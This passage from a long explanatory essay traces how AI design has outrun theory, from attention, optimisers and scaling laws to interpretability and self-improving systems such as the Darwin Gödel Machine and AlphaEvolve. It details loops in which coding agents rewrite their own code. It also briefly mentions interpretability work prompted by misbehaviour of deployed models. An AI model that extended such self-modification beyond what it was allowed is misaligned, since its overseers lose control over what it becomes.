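where *q* · *k* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A short calculation explains the √*d*. If the entries are random with variance 1, *q* · *k* typically varies by about √*d*, which is 8 when *d* is 64. Without the division, a token that scored 8 higher than another would get almost 3,000 times the weight, and gradient descent would have hardly any slope to follow. With it, the ratio is about 2.7. Vaswani's group chose many other details by trying alternatives. They hoped to extend the design to images and sound, but no theory predicted how well it would do there.

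Residual connections came from an experiment. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that an image network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. In principle the extra layers could have copied their input and matched the shallower network, so training must have failed to find a solution that existed. They made copying the default by having each block of layers compute *x* + F(*x*) instead of F(*x*), so that a block passes its input on unchanged when F(*x*) is zero. With this change, networks with 152 layers trained well.

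A simple argument suggested how to scale each block's contribution in a very deep network, and fuller mathematics followed. If 100 blocks each add an independent random change, the total is about 10 times the size of one change, but if the changes are all in the same direction, it is 100 times. Theorists therefore study networks in which each block's contribution is divided by either the square root of the depth or the depth itself. According to Simon and colleagues, transformers trained in these two ways reach different solutions, and nobody yet knows which of the two matters more.

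The original explanation for why batch normalisation works was probably wrong. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy rescaled the inputs to each unit so that they had a steady average and spread, which made training much faster. They thought it worked because later layers no longer had to keep adjusting to changes in earlier ones. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by adding shifting random noise after the rescaling. Later layers then received less stable inputs than in a network without normalisation, yet training was still fast. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalisation helps by making the error surface smoother. Transformers use a closely related method.

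Sometimes engineers had no explanation for why a design worked. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tried several replacements for the standard unit in transformers and found that some worked better. He attributed "their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, is now common in large language models.

### Optimisers

Once backpropagation has found the slopes, an optimiser decides how far to move each parameter. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the popular optimiser Adam in 2014, with a proof that it works on bowl-shaped problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof and constructed a simple bowl-shaped problem on which Adam settles on the worst possible answer. Engineers kept using Adam because it worked on their networks. Simon and colleagues say it is still "fundamentally unclear" why some optimisers beat others, including why Adam beats plain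 stochastic gradient descent on large language models.

Even plain gradient descent behaved in a way the textbook calculation did not predict. On a bowl with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the factor is −0.9, so the parameters overshoot but get closer each time. With λ = 21, it is −1.1, and they move further away. Training on the bowl is therefore stable only when λ is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example. Experiments published in 2021 showed that training a neural network tends to raise the curvature to about 2/η, where it hovers while the error continues to fall. Theorists later worked out that the overshooting itself pushes the network towards flatter regions.

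Theory did come first in one useful case. The best step size for a small network is normally too large for a wide one, and tuning it on a very large model is expensive. Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied networks of infinite width and worked out how to rescale the starting parameters and step sizes so that every layer keeps learning as the network grows. With their scaling, known as μP, the best step size hardly changes with width. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. Simon and colleagues point out that the proof concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

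### Next-word training and reinforcement learning

Information theory gave a reason to expect a lot from predicting words. By Shannon's formula, encoding a word takes log₂(1/*p*) bits if the predictor gave it probability *p*, so a better predictor compresses text better. To do well on all text, a predictor has to learn whatever regularities the text contains, including the rules of addition if it is to reliably predict what follows strings like "4,817 + 2,965 =".

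This reasoning suggested prediction as a training task, but it applies to an ideal predictor and could not be used to work out how much a real network would learn from a real amount of text. OpenAI found by testing that GPT-2 (2019) had some ability to translate and answer questions without being trained for either, and that GPT-3 (2020) could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

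Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem, such as a piece of mathematics, and a program checks the answer. Ronald Williams derived the basic update in 1992:

θ_new = θ_old + η × R × ∇log P(attempt),

where P is the probability that the model gave to its attempt, and R is the reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many attempts, this follows the slope of the success rate.

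If every attempt fails, R is always 0 and the parameters don't change. A model that succeeds once in 10 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in a batch of 64, but one that succeeds once in a million tries will do so in only about one batch in 16,000. The method therefore depends heavily on how often the model succeeds before this training begins. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised a pretrained model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model had also begun to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps, which nobody had programmed it to do. Williams's mathematics explains why training makes successful habits more common, but it didn't predict which habits would succeed.

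### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of L means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−L. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grows. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the original constants as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

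DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, and wanted to know whether a smaller model with more text would be a better use of roughly the same computing power. The formula gives these predictions:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |

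Gopher's main weakness was a shortage of training data. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent. A partial theory was useful here because it let DeepMind identify a better design before building it, even though it didn't explain why either model could answer exam questions.

The published fit was not quite right, however. Hoffmann's group had estimated the best balance of parameters and data in three ways, and the result from this formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points and got a higher floor, 1.8172, and a data exponent of 0.3658. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the discrepancy to a problem with the fitting program and to rounding of the constants. With 100 times the computing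 power, the best balance under the original formula is about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much text. Under the corrected formula, it is about 11 times as many parameters and 9 times as much text, close to the equal growth that the other two methods gave. The corrected formula still predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.97) than for Gopher (2.00).

An earlier, more expensive error dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with 100 times the computing power use about 29 times as many parameters, which left room for only 3.5 times as much text. Companies then trained very large models on too little data. Later researchers traced much of the error to Kaplan's group leaving some parameters out of their count. Engineers corrected it by measuring again, as the Wrights had done with their wrong value for air pressure.

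The formula predicts average loss, which doesn't determine a model's abilities. Two models with the same loss can make different mistakes, and a small improvement in loss could come from better spelling or better arithmetic. According to its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success rate on some programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. But the company also reported that some abilities were hard to forecast. On one test of judging past decisions, for example, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

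By 2025 the laws had held up fairly well as a guide to pretraining. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* perturbed Hoffmann's results in various ways and found that the advice on balancing parameters and data still held. But that advice covers only how to train a model with the least compute. Small models take less compute to run, so Meta trained a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning.

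Even fitting the curve involves choices that nobody derived. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a computer starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid of possible constants and keeps the best result. The grid's limits and spacing are "entirely heuristic". Nobody can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture, either. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, including the geometry of the data and a mixture of common and rare skills, and conclude that we still do not know why the loss follows this kind of curve.

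### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

The gap between theory and practice caused a public argument in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his acceptance talk, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. He described a friend's network that stopped working because another team had changed how some software rounded numbers.

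Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong, and argued that inventions "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer.

LeCun's list is weaker than it looks because he chose the later theory in each case. Radio preceded information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built one. The steam engine is a better example of an invention that came before its theory. The Wrights had a lift equation but no theory of why wings lift. Most of these inventors had a partial theory.

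LeCun's better argument comes from his own field. Neural networks already worked on many problems, but there was no guarantee that training would find a good solution. LeCun recalls that researchers therefore abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about. If he is right about the reason, insisting on theory did real damage by steering researchers towards methods with easier mathematics.

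In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was one of teaching, and that he wanted simple experiments and theorems so that people could share what they had learned. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by alchemy they meant a method that produces practical results. Rahimi's alchemists can make good glass without knowing why it is clear, unlike Yudkowsky's, who will never make gold. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how much understanding builders should want, but neither thought builders needed a full theory before they could succeed.

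### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a more general lesson from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but methods that made good use of more computing power eventually overtook those programs. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human strategy, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton recommended search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster, and wanted AI that can discover things as people do instead of containing "what we have discovered".

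The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that the winning methods contain a good deal of human design. His example was the convolutional network, then the standard way to recognise images. Its designers built in the assumption that a cat looks the same in one corner of a picture as in another, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately at every position.

Brooks is right, and the transformer contains similar choices, such as how to split text into tokens, how many layers to use and where to put the normalisation. But people could make most of these choices without knowing how people understand sentences. The choices are about how to learn, whereas Sutton was warning against building in what a mind knows. His lesson counts against theories of the mind's contents and parts, including Yudkowsky's levels of organisation and Goertzel's separate memories. It doesn't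 settle how much theory of *learning* a builder needs.

Sutton has also doubted that language models illustrate his lesson. In a 2025 interview, he said that they use enormous computing power but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

### Learning from human text

People have written down the results of their thinking in forms such as proofs, repair manuals, arguments and corrections to those arguments. A network that learns to predict this text gets the results without having to discover them. This is one way for machines to inherit human content, as Hanson called for, although the network learns the facts from text instead of having people type them in.

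The scaling formula gives a rough idea of how much a model takes from its text. Early in training, each token surprises the model more than it would at the end. Adding up this extra surprise over the whole text measures the information that the model has gained. If we treat Hoffmann's formula as Chinchilla's learning curve, the total is

β/(1 − β) × B/D^β × D ≈ 0.40 × 0.142 × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10¹⁰ nats,

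or about 115 billion bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The corrected constants give about 90 billion. By comparison, nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training a GPT-2-style model, has about 600 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is about 200,000 bits, not counting the general software it relies on. In this sense the text supplied roughly half a million times as much as the program.

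Many of those bits encode facts, such as the populations of towns, that have little to do with general ability. As with the genome, a short program may also have taken a lot of work to find. Still, the theory-first view holds only if the part that learning supplies is small, and for language models it is very large.

Training on human text also helps with the search that follows. An untrained network picks tokens more or less at random. With a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁵⁰, so reinforcement learning would have no successes to build on. DeepSeek's model started at 15.6 per cent because it had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text.

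In some fields a machine can learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Chess and Go have exact rules and undisputed results, so a computer can generate and score any number of games. Most subjects people write about have neither. The success of language models is therefore good evidence that builders can find capable systems without a full theory when a huge written record of human intelligence already exists, but much weaker evidence that they could have done so without that record.

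### Towards a theory of training

Simon and 13 colleagues argue that a real theory of deep learning is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with mechanics in physics, and expect it to predict mainly overall quantities such as the loss. They admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field and that working with large models "remains more alchemy than science".

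One reason for optimism about a theory of deep learning is that researchers know the exact rule by which a network's parameters change, and can record every parameter at every step. The process is hard to understand because it is complex, but simplified versions help. If you remove the nonlinear step from every unit, for example, you can solve some cases exactly, and the solutions show that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Another reason for optimism is that networks with different architectures, and even ones trained on pictures and on text, often come to represent things in similar ways, though how similar they look depends on the measure.

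Simplification can also remove what a theory was meant to explain. The first successful theory of infinitely wide networks described networks in which each parameter barely moves during training. The mathematics is tractable, but these networks never learn new internal features, which real networks regularly do. Theorists had to find a different infinite-width limit, and that work led to μP.

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one. They say that the most interesting systems are recent and that experiments on them are now quick and cheap. They expect answers to their main open questions within about ten years. They may get them, but one of these questions is what makes a good optimiser, and engineers had to choose one long ago without knowing the answer.

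### What individual neurons do

A theory of training would explain how a network gets its parameters, but not necessarily what the finished network does with them, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field had mostly given up on interpreting a network one neuron at a time. One neuron in an early image network, for example, seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was that networks represent more ideas than they have neurons, so they pack unrelated ideas into the same ones. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the ideas mixed together in the first.

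Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped discover some of the original examples, but now thinks that he and others misread them. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain mysterious. Odd combinations often make sense once you watch them develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

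Other work supports parts of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's behaviour can be explained with about as few neurons as features extracted by a second network. Cammarata's colleagues followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in one model, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

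In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. One neuron responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

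Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods can produce convincing explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. Tigges and colleagues did make a useful check of this kind by comparing their neurons with random directions in the same network. Model size is another problem. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

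According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings are understood. That figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent may conflict less than they seem to, because you can know what nearly every part of a machine does and still be unable to say how millions of them together produce a proof.

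Engineers built these models without any such catalogue of neurons. Cammarata found that changes meant to help deep image networks learn had also, unintentionally, made the last layer of one network almost completely readable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to fully understand how networks work, has moved over the past year towards nearer-term safety research, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour by models already in use.

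## Can learning systems find better designs for themselves?

Engineers chose the architecture, optimiser and training tasks of today's language models, and gradient descent set the parameters. If a machine could make those choices too, builders would only have to find a system good enough to start improving itself. The partial-theory view counts on something like this. OpenCog's plan for learning through experience is one version, but "self-adaptation" covers changes of very different depth. A system may change:

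- Its knowledge in use. If you tell a language model that "blicket" means a red cube, it can use the word for the rest of the conversation, though its parameters stay the same. Notes that a system saves and rereads work in a similar way.
- Its parameters, as gradient descent does during training.
- Its learning rule, the procedure that decides how experience changes the parameters.
- Its own code or architecture, such as the tools it can use or the way its units connect.

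Learning systems routinely change their knowledge and parameters, but these changes stay within a design that people have already chosen. A system has to change its learning rule, code or architecture to move to a different design.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that could rewrite any part of itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. One part of the machine deals with the world while another searches for proofs. The builder gives it axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards and costs, its own starting code, and whatever people know about its environment. The proof searcher then looks for a rewrite for which it can prove that

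u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is),

where u is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. When it finds a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. So if a quick fix would block a much better rewrite that the machine would find a minute later, the inequality is false and sound axioms will not prove it. Schmidhuber could therefore show that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms and resources.

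A programmer can easily prove that a new sorting routine is an improvement by showing that it always returns the same list as the old one and takes fewer steps. Most useful changes to an AI system are harder to prove beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a program that writes software. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained and on the tasks it will be given, and a testing tool tuned for one setting may cause the model to make mistakes in another. To prove that the tool helps, someone would have to work out from billions of parameters how the model will behave on tasks that nobody has set yet.

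Unlimited computing power would not remove the difficulty entirely, because any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Limited power makes the difficulty much worse, because the proof searcher uses a form of Levin's search, which is far too slow unless a short program can generate the proof. Schmidhuber accepts that a real machine can't benefit from improvements it can't prove within its time and memory, but this doesn't worry him because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". In practice humans do a great deal without one, as Smeaton did with the steam engine. A Gödel machine would have to meet something like Yudkowsky's standard, a step-by-step explanation of why the design works, every time it changed a line of its own code.

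### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The agent is itself made of code, so it can work on itself. The loop goes as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple agent. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
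2. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose one new feature.
4. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Keep the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Then return to step 2.

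Zhang and colleagues ran the loop 80 times, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, one of their two benchmarks. The SWE-bench score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On the other benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. One would expect this gap because testing is noisier than proof. An agent that can solve a third of all tasks will typically score 6 or 7 percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 50, so some of the lead of the best-scoring agent among many is probably luck.

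The full system beat two control runs, each missing one part of the loop. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents could improve but the modifier could not, and progress soon tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The line of agents that led to the winner on SWE-bench twice dropped below its parent's score, at rounds 4 and 56, before beating all its predecessors. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned this line at round 4.

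The improvements carried over to another language model and, to some extent, between benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original agent, it solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks. In the evolved agent, it solved 59.5 per cent. An agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, double the original agent's score. Evolving an agent on Polyglot helped less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

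But the agent's changes resemble features that human engineers build. It learned to view a file by line numbers, replace one piece of text instead of a whole file, make several attempts and have a model choose the best, and take its earlier attempts into account. The evolved agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent with independently checked results. People also chose the language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, and kept them fixed. The system changed its code but not its parameters or its learning rule. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite the model's training program, but left this for later because such training takes so much computation.

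They also assumed that an agent better at programming tasks will be better at improving itself. Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the record of a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent that is mediocre at programming can therefore still be favored if its descendants do well. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit its own self-modification procedure, and has made gains in more than one field.

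### Searching for learning rules

*AutoML-Zero* searched for learning programs without using a language model. Each program had three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn, and was built from a set of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. The search scored programs by their accuracy on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of tiny picture apart.

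Every program in the starting population was empty. In each cycle, the computer removed the oldest program, picked about ten others at random, and made a randomly altered copy of the best of those. A run typically used 100 to 1,000 processor cores for five days, and each core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, for a total of roughly 90 billion to 4 trillion programs. Good programs for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10¹² (40 bits of selection), so random guessing would have found a few at best.

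Evolutionary search found a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation. The researchers had made this easier by using random neural networks to label the data, so a neural network was the right answer. On real pictures, the best evolved programs then beat a simple network trained by gradient descent, using techniques such as averaging the parameters over time. When data was scarce, the search produced something like dropout, a well-known method of adding noise during training. Human researchers had already invented most of these methods, but the search found them without using the researchers' reasoning, because half-finished learning programs scored better than empty ones.

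In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the basic ideas of reinforcement learning. One of these is the value function, an estimate of how much reward an agent can still expect from its present situation. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, went a long way towards answering it. They searched over learning rules that took the form of a neural network:

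1. Many agents play Atari video games. Each agent's network chooses actions and also makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. The rule network looks at what an agent did and what happened next, and sets targets for the agent's actions and predictions.
3. The agent changes its parameters to get closer to those targets.
4. The computer works out how a slight change to the rule would have affected the reward that agents earned after learning, and adjusts the rule accordingly.

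The signal is still reward, but the search can calculate how small changes to the rule would affect it, so gradient descent can improve the rule much faster than random changes could. The search used about 600 million steps of play per game, equal to three ordinary training runs. The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on 57 Atari games, averaged over the middle half of the games, where a human tester scores 1, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). Disco57 beat the human-designed rules and also worked on games not used in the search, including the dungeon game NetHack. A version discovered on a wider range of environments did better still.

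Oh and colleagues found that the predictions picked out upcoming events such as large rewards, and moments when the agent would be unsure what to do. No one had programmed the system to predict these things in particular. But people had decided that agents should make predictions and learn by gradient descent, and had designed the networks and chosen the games.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches over computer code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results, which is the only signal the search receives. A run may need only thousands of suggestions from the model, though testing a single one can take hours. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's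 method of 1969. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists improvements to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the low-level code for multiplying matrices. Some of that code helps to train Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, and DeepMind reported that the improved code cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve thus slightly improved the process that produces its successor, but even if every round saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

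Users have to give AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. The evaluator can be the hard part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Shaping the search by hand in this way requires a partial theory of the problem. The language model seems easier to replace. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems.

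DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to look for learning rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a search over methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. Many of these methods minimise regret by keeping a running total of how much better each option would have done and choosing the options with high totals more often. AlphaEvolve found a variant, VAD-CFR, that discounts these totals more or less heavily depending on how much they have been fluctuating. VAD-CFR beat the leading methods. The researchers call some of its mechanisms non-intuitive, but it is recognisably related to the methods it beat.

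### Agents in AI laboratories

AI companies now use language models to help develop the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the research tasks they are given. Between March and October, the share they finished without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

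EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the agents' success rate as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. As OpenAI warned, this variation makes the overall trend harder to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from half to four-fifths, overall success rises from 40 to 52 per cent even though the agents are no better.

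Most of this work was not design. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September with the same main title, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. They had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

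There are signs that agents have begun to contribute ideas as well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts interviews in which OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But the staff said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the most direct evidence here of language models helping to design better language models. However, it rests on the recollections of staff who also complained about the agents' research judgement, and "helped" could mean many things. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

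AI assistance does seem to speed up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If both figures are right, AI assistance raised the rate by about 70 per cent. But the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

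Tests outside the companies have had more mixed results. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives a coding agent one of ten research projects and four hours on a graphics processor, and asks it to improve the training algorithm. Agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably, and their success depends heavily on how much thinking they are allowed to do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research questions, but leaves open whether AI needs that skill to keep improving itself.

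### New designs and borrowed ideas

None of these searches has produced a new kind of general system without human theory. Disco57 comes closest to an original idea about learning, since nobody specified what its agents should predict, but people had built a place for those predictions into the design. AutoML-Zero had far more freedom, and it got from empty programs to roughly where human researchers were in 1986, plus a few later techniques.

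Systems that use language models have gone further, but it is almost impossible to separate their searches from human theory. A model that suggests a change to a coding agent has learned from a huge number of papers and programs written by software designers. AutoML-Zero tested at least tens of billions of random changes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 changes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a language model's suggestion is clearly much more likely to help than a random change. Much of the theory enters through the training text, even if the people running the search add none. This fits the partial-theory view, but it is less reassuring if Deutsch and Voss are right that the field's basic ideas are wrong, because the model has learned those ideas too.

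Still, a new design can develop gradually. The transformer combined attention, residual connections and normalisation, all of which engineers already had. A long series of modest changes might produce something just as new, as it did in the evolution of brains. Eighty rounds on a fixed benchmark are too few to show whether it would.

It is also not clear that a lack of originality is what holds these systems back. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, along with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematical mistakes can be found that quickly, but a new architecture may need a long and expensive training run before anyone knows whether it is better. Agents that suggest more designs will not speed up the search much if testing them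 is the slow part.

To test whether a model can invent a design rather than recall it, researchers could train one only on text from before 2014, when Bahdanau and his colleagues introduced attention for translation. They could then give it computers and a translation task, and see whether it came up with attention or something as good. A success would show that a machine can make a design advance that was not in its sources, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the model would have had less text to learn from.

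## Have today's systems reached the region, and whose predictions held?

A system in the target region would learn and solve problems about as well as people do, and across about as wide a range. No single test covers that whole range, so any answer has to use results from very different kinds of tasks.

### Proofs, exams and day-long tasks

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*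 (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

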